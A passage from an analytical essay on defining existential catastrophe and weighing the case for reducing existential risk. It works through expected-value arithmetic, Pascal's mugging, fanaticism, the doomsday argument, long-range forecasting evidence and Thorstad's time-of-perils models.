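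Whether the billion-year society counts as a catastrophe under this definition depends on the probability and value of each possible future. Suppose extinction has a 50 per cent chance and a value of 0, the billion-year society a 40 per cent chance and a value of 1, and a civilisation spread across the stars a 10 per cent chance. If the interstellar civilisation is worth 1,000,000, the expected value of the future is 100,000.4. A world government that irrevocably committed humanity to the billion-year society would reduce that to 1, a loss of more than 99.99 per cent. But if the interstellar civilisation is worth only 2, the expected value is 0.6, and the same government would raise it to 1.

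The probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the values differ. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about, so each reader can supply their own ideal. This improves on Bostrom's classification, because people can use the definition whether their hopes are modest or extravagant. But a total utilitarian who thinks humanity has a one in ten chance of settling the stars will still reach Bostrom's verdict.

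Greaves mentions that if humanity simply never settles space, one could say that no event has occurred, and so no catastrophe. That would exempt a billion-year society that drifted into its way of life, but not one whose way of life a world government had imposed. It seems odd for whether something is a catastrophe to depend on whether anyone formally decided on it.

### The long reflection

Ord wants humanity first to reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls "existential security". Humanity would then begin a "long reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is, so nobody has to settle on an ideal future beforehand.

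Cremer and Kemp object that people must decide what humanity's potential is before they can identify threats to it or know when they are safe from them. They acknowledge, as a partial answer, that hardly anyone would like to live in a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would rule out many futures that might be good. People can therefore agree to avoid these catastrophes before they agree on what future they want.

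But Ord's list also includes dystopias, and people have to decide now what counts as one. They also disagree about which measures are safe, and agreeing about asteroids settles neither question. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology will see a slowdown in technology as a danger, while others may see the danger in faster progress.

Cremer and Kemp also think that Ord tacitly assumes a particular ideal future. He dwells admiringly on expansion into space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, and he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why people who prize freedom or equality should agree. Cremer and Kemp see further evidence in his policy recommendations. Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet according to them he recommends research into making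 advanced systems safe instead of delaying or stopping them. They suspect that he either thinks such technology is inevitable or wants it for what it could achieve. Only the second explanation would show that he has an ideal future in mind, since a person can dread a technology they think is inevitable.

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, an interview for the website Edge, Ord said that a "vision of this wonderful and vast future" inspires him to think about existential risks. But a reader who doesn't hold that vision can still share his fear of extinction, collapse and tyranny.

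The long reflection would be demanding for human beings. Maheshwari explains that Ord invites readers to think of humanity as a single agent and to imagine what it would decide if it were sufficiently rational and wise. She replies that humanity is fragmented and has no procedure for making decisions as a group. Ord comes close here to relying on the moral improvement that sceptics doubt. But he relies on it for what happens after humanity is safe, and someone who thinks the long reflection would end in bitter argument can still want humanity to survive.

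Cremer and Kemp see some merit in Bostrom's bluntness, because readers can easily spot and reject a stated commitment to technological maturity, whereas a neutral-sounding word can hide the same commitment even from the researcher who uses it. They also complain that none of these definitions specifies how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, makes the related point that no fact can settle disputes about what "potential" means. Taken literally, the word "permanent" also excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for a billion years before it recovers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can cover that disaster because it doesn't mention permanence, but it leaves "a large fraction" just as vague.

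### Studying extinction on its own

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. Two are mainly scientific, covering the causes of global catastrophes and what could lead to human extinction. Philosophers would study whether and why extinction would be bad ("extinction ethics") and, separately, how different forms of society compare and what it would mean to lose our potential ("existential ethics"). Cremer and Kemp expect some overlap, since deciding whether a protective measure is proportionate requires some view of what it protects.

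The division would let a biologist estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without having an opinion about posthumans. It would also help clear up a confusion about Ord's figure of one in six. This is his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, but according to Cremer and Kemp, the media repeatedly report it as the risk of extinction.

The field might also win more allies. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, whereas concern about stagnation depends much more on a particular idea of desirable development. Even Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risks" whenever that plainer term will do.

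They also give an example of what the field would lose. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. A researcher who studied only extinction would classify this as a volcanic disaster, although the regime did most of the harm when it took power. Cremer and Kemp could assign the regime to existential ethics, where they suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject. That seems the best way to count tyranny as a catastrophe without counting the billion-year society as one, because people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that some societies are intolerable.

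Even a field that studied only extinction would have to decide who counts as a survivor. Cremer and Kemp want the field to study *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living people what future they want. Greaves is concerned with the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, whatever its species by then. If all humans gradually and freely became posthuman, Cremer and Kemp's researchers might have to record an extinction, as Rubin would want, but Greaves could say that nothing bad had happened.

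## Giving a good future a probability instead of predicting it

Greaves measures an existential catastrophe by the expected value it destroys, which people can estimate without knowing how the future will turn out. Defenders of existential risk reduction rely on this in their first reply to the charge of utopianism. A person can work to prevent extinction because humanity might have a long and good future, even if she thinks it probably won't, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without predicting a fire.

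### The break-even credence

Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in 10<sup>10</sup> (one in ten billion), and the same money could instead save 1,000 people for certain. Suppose also that the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives worth living, as in Bostrom's calculation for a population that never leaves the Earth. Let p be the donor's credence that humanity will go on to have those lives if it escapes extinction now. To keep the sums simple, count every other future as worth nothing. The project's expected gain is then

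p × 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-10</sup> = p × 10<sup>6</sup> lives.

This equals 1,000 lives when p is 0.001, so the donor breaks even at a credence of one in a thousand.

| Credence in the long future | Expected lives from the project | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | The project |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | The project |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 0.000001 | 1 | Saving 1,000 people |

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that humanity will ruin itself should still prefer the project to saving the 1,000 people by ten to one. It would be strange to call her a utopian. But she does believe that the chance of a very long future is well above one in a thousand, and a critic can ask for her evidence. A critic who puts the chance at one in a million should save the 1,000 people.

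The donor also needs more optimism the less the project reduces the risk. If it lowered the risk by only one in 10<sup>13</sup>, she would have to be certain that the long future would follow just to break even, with an expected gain of 1,000 lives. When the effect is small enough and the future modest enough, the argument does require the faith that critics complain about. Defenders can avoid this by showing that the project has a larger effect, or by supposing that the future could be much larger.

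### Bostrom's 1 per cent

Bostrom's 2013 article considers a much larger future, in which minds run mainly on computers and use the resources of the accessible universe. He estimated that such a future could contain at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a century each. He then gave this estimate "a mere 1 per cent chance of being correct". Even so, he wrote, lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, which is 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

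His own figures give a different answer. A billionth is 10<sup>-9</sup> and a percentage point is 10<sup>-2</sup>, so the reduction in risk is 10<sup>-20</sup>, and

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

The published result is too small by a factor of ten billion. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this and asked for help in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, where someone confirmed the correct figure. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, had repeated the published result.

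The slip understates Bostrom's case, but it is unsettling that an error of this size doesn't change his recommendation. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake, the same tiny reduction in risk would match saving a billion people for certain even if our credence that such a vast future is possible were only 10<sup>-23</sup>, so almost any doubt that it is impossible would be enough.

Bostrom's 1 per cent is the chance that a technologically mature civilisation could produce so many lives. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity survives long enough to become one and then chooses to create those lives. If that chance is also 1 per cent, the expected gain falls to 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which is still far more than enough. In a note to the passage, Bostrom says that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues for theories that add up value, and that he will not discuss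 them there.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics who found the argument too optimistic can now object that it needs hardly any optimism, because it multiplies a tiny probability by a huge value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described this problem in a 2007 blog post and named it Pascal's mugging. His mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays him. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger instead offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward.

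Pascal wants to maximise expected happiness. A mugger offers to pay him back generously if he hands over his money, but Pascal doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an online post, quotes the exchange, in which Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>-16</sup>). Pascal's ten livres are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger points out that 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange for them, and offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics.

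This resembles Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. But the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the mugger offers only a finite reward, so we can't dismiss him by refusing to reason about infinity.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without the magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, citing research on humanity's long-term future. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that buying the pint has one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of preventing an existential catastrophe through some untraceable chain of events. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake and Bostrom's 1 per cent, the pint would be worth ten billion lives in expectation.

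The descendant could reply that refusing might prevent a catastrophe just as easily. If he has no reason to think either more likely, the chances cancel out and he can keep his money. This is a good answer in his case, but anyone who gives it must also explain why the chances don't cancel out for a project meant to reduce existential risk. That seems easy to explain for a telescope that looks for asteroids, and harder for a political campaign. Bostrom himself warns that people could use speculative risks to justify aggression or oppressive security measures, and that clumsy attempts to reduce existential risk could easily increase it.

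Defenders also deny that their cause is a Pascal's mugging. An EA Forum post compares it to voting, since one vote almost never decides a national election, but few people think voters are being tricked. Similarly, a single donor's effect is tiny mainly because she is one of many. Existential risk as a whole may not be small, and in 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical.

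The comparison works for the project in the break-even example, because ten million projects like it would together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, a reasonable aim for a large international effort. It doesn't work for Bostrom's 10<sup>-20</sup>, because even if each of the eight billion people alive carried out a project with that effect, the total reduction would be less than one in ten billion. Elections also have rules for how many votes are needed to win, whereas nobody knows how much work it takes to lower existential risk by a given amount.

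### Fanaticism and ignoring small chances

Philosophers call Pascal's policy fanaticism. A fanatic in this sense holds that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some gain so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no upper limit on value is committed to this view. The worry also applies to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of longtermist projects, which can depend on tiny chances of enormous gains.

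The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites the philosophers Monton and Smith for this kind of response. It fits how people behave, since they don't stay indoors for fear of meteorites. It would also let Pascal refuse the mugger. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell a credence of 10<sup>-16</sup> from one of 10<sup>-20</sup>, although Pascal should hand over his wallet at the first and keep it at the second.

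One difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that people can divide almost any risk into parts small enough to ignore. The chance of dying on one car journey is tiny, so a driver who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over a lifetime of driving is considerable. She could avoid this by judging the habit of not wearing one instead of each journey. But then it seems fair for a donor to judge the whole effort to prevent extinction instead of her own contribution, and the chance that the whole effort succeeds may not be small.

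A second difficulty comes from a series of swaps. The first replaces saving 1,000 people for certain with a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000, which nearly everyone would agree is an improvement. Each later swap also multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. If every swap was an improvement, and a series of improvements makes things better overall, this gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain, as the fanatic says. Anyone who disagrees must refuse one of the swaps, and it is hard to say which. Someone with a fixed probability cut-off would have to refuse the swap that crosses it, even if the next gamble offered a trillion times as many lives for almost the same probability.

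Neither position is comfortable, but a cut-off would not support the charge of utopianism. A donor who ignored every chance below one in a billion would reject the project in the break-even example, which has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, even if she were certain that a perfect future would follow.

### Estimates with little evidence behind them

Pascal might also suspect that he is bad at estimating expected value. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises him to allow for such mistakes when he plans ahead. This gives him a reason to turn down some offers that will look attractive when he hears them, but a large enough promise can still persuade him.

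Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more drastic correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing partly against people who told GiveWell that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, since any imaginable probability of success would give them a higher expected value than other charities. Karnofsky objected that a rough guess should not count as much as a careful measurement just because both give the same number.

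His everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three five-star reviews and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-ranking website applied the same idea by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all set at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Under this formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The site's average serves as a prior, the belief a person starts with before looking at the particular case. The less evidence she has about the case, the closer she should stay to the prior.

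For charities, Karnofsky let the prior for how much good an action does have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units one likes. Suppose someone then estimates the value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + s<sup>2</sup>).

An estimate of 10 falls to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. A mugger's promise, X, is so poorly supported that its error, s, is about as large as X. Setting s equal to X gives an adjusted value of X / (1 + X<sup>2</sup>), or slightly less than 1/X. Doubling the offer therefore roughly halves the reason to accept it. Pascal reasoned similarly when he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres.

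*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the cause with the highest estimate will usually turn out to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three causes are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the luckiest error. Someone who compares hundreds of causes and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect to have overestimated it.

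But Karnofsky's formula depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, an action ten standard deviations better than average is practically impossible, yet people have taken such actions. Khatchadourian describes how Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, talked his captain out of a nuclear strike the captain had ordered during the Cuban missile crisis. Arkhipov may have saved more people that day than most doctors save in a career.

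Karnofsky says the same method works on logarithms, which suit quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose the typical action has a value of 1, most actions fall within a factor of ten of that, and someone estimates a project's value at 10<sup>10</sup>, give or take a factor of 100. The adjusted central estimate is 100, which is a hundred million times lower than the original but still a hundred times the value of a typical action. A larger original estimate with the same error would raise the adjusted one. Pascal can therefore refuse the mugger on principle only if the error grows with the size of the promised payoff.

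Karnofsky admits that he doesn't know which actions to average and that he trusts his intuitions more than his formula. But he identifies a weakness in the case for reducing existential risk. In the break-even example, the donor's least reliable number is the project's effect of one in 10<sup>10</sup>. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, she breaks even only if the long future is certain.

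### The technological completion conjecture

A credence above 0.001 in a vast future requires some reason to think the long run is not completely unknowable. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) argues that the long run may even be easier to predict than the short run. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but still know that she will have arrived after five hours. Bostrom also sets a low standard for predictability, which is met if we can rule out some scenario or if some sets of credences are less reasonable than others. He told Khatchadourian that what matters is whether we can find "some sufficient reason for updating our credence function". This standard demands much less than prophecy, but Bostrom still has to supply the reasons.

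One of those reasons is his technological completion conjecture. Bostrom suggests that unless people effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Which research gets funded this decade may not matter much, because general advances will sooner or later make the neglected inventions easy. If history started again, the industrial revolution might come at another time or place, or inventions might arrive gradually instead, but after a hundred thousand years much the same machines would probably exist.

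Bostrom explains that the conjecture would fail if some technology were physically possible but too hard for anyone to develop, however long they tried, or if people were able to develop a technology but never did. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't apply to a world in which research stops. The evidence for it is the way useful knowledge has accumulated over recorded history, which is a short period to generalise from.

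If the conjecture holds, we can be fairly confident that a lasting civilisation could settle other stars or run minds on computers, provided these things are possible at all. It doesn't show that people would do them. Bostrom also avoids calling technological development "progress", because greater capability need not make life better.

The conjecture also gives a reason for pessimism. If people eventually obtain every important capability, they will obtain the destructive ones too. In 2013 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for an easy way to cause enormous harm that nobody can defend against. A civilisation that keeps drawing will find the black ball if there is one, unless it first learns to coordinate well enough to protect itself. So the conjecture makes it more likely both that humanity could have a vast future and that it will destroy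 itself first. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom expects one of these extremes, and thinks a future in which life continues much as it is becomes less likely the further ahead one looks. He therefore thinks the Earth-bound future in his most modest calculation is unlikely.

### What 25-year forecasts can tell us

The conjecture is an argument, and the track record of long-range predictions would be better evidence, but that record is surprisingly hard to establish. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score, or depend on data that nobody collects any more. Some forecasts did well. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population was easier to predict because it changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already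 been born by 1980.

The best direct test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political experts' predictions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

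They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Experts among the forecasters | 4 of 13 in 1988, 11 of 34 in 1997 | 9 of 34 in 1997 |
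| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The proliferation experts clearly did better than the non-experts. They also beat a formula based on how often changes actually happened, which the forecasters couldn't know in advance. When the experts gave an event a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the formula, but expertise made no significant difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

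This is evidence against the view that nobody can say anything useful about events decades away. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, the samples were small, and the years covered were fairly calm. The participants also spent only about a minute on each country.

Forecasters in the study could choose only among 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, and the researchers told them to round down to 0 if that seemed closer. As a result, 65 per cent of all their answers were 0. A credence of 0.001, which the break-even example depends on, would also have been rounded to 0, so the study can't show whether anyone is good at judging chances that small.

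In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the non-experts put it at 18 per cent. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, because they had given it a lower probability. People who are good at predicting ordinary events can seem good at predicting catastrophes until one happens.

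The study also found that the forecasters generally raised their risk estimates too little as the period grew longer, at least when they had started with a risk of 10 per cent or more. This mistake makes long futures seem more likely than they are, since even a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster compounds to 63 per cent over a century.

The same mistake would be enormous over a billion years. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk would have to be less than about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists estimate for this century. For a chance of 0.001, it would have to be about seven in ten million. So a donor who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six for this century and gives the long future a probability of 0.001 must also give some probability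 to a time of perils, after which the risk falls and stays extremely low.

### The doomsday argument

A donor with a high credence in a vast future also has to explain why she finds herself so near its beginning. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom wrote his doctoral dissertation on the doomsday argument, which uses probability theory to infer how long civilisation will last. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and that they seem equally likely at first. Either humanity dies out after 200 billion people have lived, or it lasts until 10<sup>16</sup> have lived. The argument then goes as follows:

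1. You should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who will ever live.
2. If humanity dies out early, half of all people are among the first 100 billion, so your chance of being one of them is one in two.
3. If it lasts, only one person in 100,000 is among the first 100 billion.
4. You are in fact among them, and this is 50,000 times more likely if humanity dies out early.

Your credence in the long future should therefore fall from one half to about one in 50,000, far below the break-even point of one in a thousand. The project's expected gain then falls from 500,000 lives to 20. To end up at the break-even point, you would have to start about 98 per cent sure of the long future, and defenders say they don't need that kind of confidence.

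Supposing an even larger future doesn't strengthen the case for reducing existential risk. If the future holds ten times as many people, the doomsday argument makes it ten times less likely, so the expected number of lives stays the same. Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives would support the case no more than 10<sup>16</sup> would. The doomsday argument would therefore defeat both Pascal's mugging and most of the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority.

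The main reply is that the argument leaves out the evidence that you exist. If a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will ever exist, and you find that you exist, you might think the larger number more likely, since it gave more chances for one of the people to be you. Philosophers call this principle the self-indication assumption. By the same reasoning, since the long future contains 50,000 times as many people as the short one, your existence multiplies the odds of the long future over the short one by 50,000. This cancels the effect of finding yourself among the first 100 billion, and your credence in the long future returns to one half.

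Many philosophers distrust this principle because it seems to prove too much. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many people as the other. The principle implies that the more populous theory is almost certainly true, and that the physicists don't need to do an experiment. Others reject the first step of the doomsday argument, which treats you as a random pick from all humans. They ask why the group shouldn't be all primates, or everyone who has ever heard of the argument, since each choice gives a different answer.

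There is no agreed solution, but a donor doesn't need one to decide. Suppose she gives the main reply only a 10 per cent chance of being right and otherwise accepts the doomsday argument. If her credence in the long future began at 0.5, it falls to about 0.05, which is still fifty times the break-even point. If it began at 0.01, like that of the pessimist who expected humanity to ruin itself, it falls to almost exactly the break-even point of 0.001.

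## Whether the argument needs risk to fall after this century

Critics say that the case for reducing existential risk assumes humanity will solve its problems. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this complaint most precisely. He argues that the problem humanity has to solve is existential risk itself, because a high risk that never falls would soon end the long future on which the argument depends. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), later revised and published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* as *High risk, low reward*, he concluded that people who think the risk is very high have no more reason than optimists to spend money on reducing it, and often have less. Most people assume the opposite, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) points out, since a bigger danger usually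 deserves more attention.

### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that assumes every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing valuable comes after it.

Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> of surviving two centuries, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the future is worth

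v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by 1 − r removes its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r), which gives S = (1 − r)/r. The whole future is therefore worth 4v if r is 0.2 and 999v if r is 0.001.

Now suppose a project lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, v, and a further future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The project therefore adds

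fr × v/r = fv.

With r at 0.2 and f at 0.1, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. This raises the chance of getting 5v by two percentage points, so the project adds 0.1v. Because r cancels out, a cut from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent would also add 0.1v. A higher risk means the project can prevent more, but it also shortens the future that the project protects, and these effects balance exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v.

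Bostrom's frugal calculation of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is based on humanity surviving for ten million centuries without an existential catastrophe. Thorstad recalculates the figure in his paper on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the expected number of future lives drops to about four billion. If it stays at 0.1 per cent, the number is about 10<sup>12</sup>, one ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

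### How high the risk is now

Thorstad uses 20 per cent because several well-known estimates are close to it. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave 50 per cent, but for the collapse of civilisation, which humanity might survive.

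Jim Holt, reviewing Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, describes how Ord reached some of his figures. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in a thousand. A full-scale war might kill 250 million people through explosions and fires, but he thinks even the nuclear winter afterwards would probably spare places like New Zealand. He puts the risk from artificial intelligence at one in ten, which is most of his total for all risks. As far as Holt can tell, Ord got this figure by multiplying a one in two chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century by a one in five chance that this ends in catastrophe. If the second guess were one in fifty, the total would fall from about 17 per cent to about 8 per cent.

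In the simple model, such a revision wouldn't change the value of cutting the risk by a tenth. But cutting it by a tenth may be harder when the risk is large, and Thorstad also considers projects that remove a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one point adds 0.05v if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v if it is 2 per cent, so pessimism about the risk makes such a project less valuable.

### How far and how soon the risk must fall

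All this assumes that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. Under the time of perils hypothesis, they are safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, its future is then worth 10,000v instead of 5v. A project that raises the chance of survival by two percentage points is therefore worth 200v, which is 2,000 times as much as it was when the risk stayed constant. If the risk fell only to 1 in 100, the project would be worth 2v.

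The timing matters too. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and r<sub>l</sub> the risk per century after they end. In Thorstad's model, the gain from the project is

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>.

The first part is the gain within the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks by a fifth with every additional century at 20 per cent. For a cut of one tenth in this century's risk, the formula gives these results:

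| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad illustrates the effect of N with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend and she can expect a long and happy life afterwards, she should put great effort into surviving. If it lasts for a year, her chance of surviving is less than one in 10<sup>35</sup>, and she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

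The table also shows that pessimism weakens the argument only when it extends to later centuries. If only this century is dangerous, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, because there is more to prevent and the future beyond it is just as long. Someone can therefore accept Ord's one-in-six estimate and still think it extremely important to lower the risk, but not if she expects the same danger for the next five thousand years.

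Thorstad's model makes the risk drop all at once, but a slow decline can be enough for the argument if it continues. Suppose the risk in each century is 20 per cent divided by the century's number, counting this one as the first, so that it is 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the next and 6.7 per cent in the third. The risk would take 2,000 centuries to reach 1 in 10,000. Humanity would still have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add about 40v from those million years alone.

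The later centuries don't have to be perfectly safe either. Suppose the usual risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century, but each later century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being as dangerous as ours. The average risk is then about 3 in 10,000, and the project still adds about 67v. If one later century in ten were that dangerous, it would add only about 1v. So the argument still works if some later centuries are dangerous, but the first example has only one every hundred thousand years. That would be very rare, given that humans invented nuclear weapons after only a few thousand years of civilisation.

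### Growing value and lasting protection

Before turning to the time of perils, Thorstad tries to rescue the astronomical value thesis in other ways. One is to let later centuries be worth more than this one, as they would be if more people lived longer and happier lives. In his linear model the second century from now is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. In the quadratic model they are worth 4v and 9v, and in the cubic model 8v and 27v. With constant risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds:

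| Growth in value | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 75,000,000v |

A person who hopes for a glorious future gains little from that hope if she also expects a 20 per cent risk in every century, because humanity will probably be gone before then. Thorstad is right that growth makes pessimism matter more. But the last row weakens his case somewhat, since 60 centuries' worth of value is a lot to gain from cutting risk by two percentage points. He doubts that cubic growth is realistic. It would require something like humanity soon starting to expand into space in every direction at once.

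Another possibility is that people could make later centuries safer too. Founding an institution that abolished all existential risk for the next N centuries would add only N times v. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever would add

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, permanently cutting the risk by one tenth adds five ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths adds 45v. The larger cut is extraordinarily ambitious, since it would have to last for as long as humanity exists, yet it adds less than a quarter of the 200v that the ordinary project adds when the risk falls by itself.

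Holt uses nearly the same mathematics to make a different complaint, that each halving of the risk is worth more than the last, so he sees "no stable equilibrium point short of bankruptcy." He supposes a permanent risk of one in six per century, which gives humanity an expected future of six centuries, worth 6V. Halving the risk for good would double this to 12V. (Holt counts the present century in full. Thorstad's formula gives 5v and 11v, but the halving adds the value of six centuries either way.) Halving the risk again would add 12V, and a third halving would add 24V.

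Holt takes the point further by imagining that humanity gives up every dangerous technology and lives by foraging, writing lyric poems and composing fugues. Only the natural risk of 1 in 10,000 would remain, and the future would be worth 10,000V. Ord rejects this sacrifice because he thinks humanity needs risky technologies to flourish. But by Holt's figures, the foragers' future would be worth more than ours unless a century of their lives were worth less than about 1/1,700 of a century of ours.

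Holt's conclusion requires that more spending can always buy another lasting reduction in risk. If extra spending eventually bought almost no permanent safety, someone who maximised expected value would stop before going bankrupt. Holt also assumes that our efforts have lasting effects, and if they affect only this century, the simple model caps their value at v. Thorstad therefore thinks that high, unending risk makes consequentialism less demanding, because future people are less likely to exist and we can spend more on people alive now. But anyone who answers Thorstad's objection by accepting a time of perils faces Holt's problem again, because a two-point reduction in risk would then be worth 200v, which could justify nearly any sacrifice by the present century.

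### Wisdom and institutions

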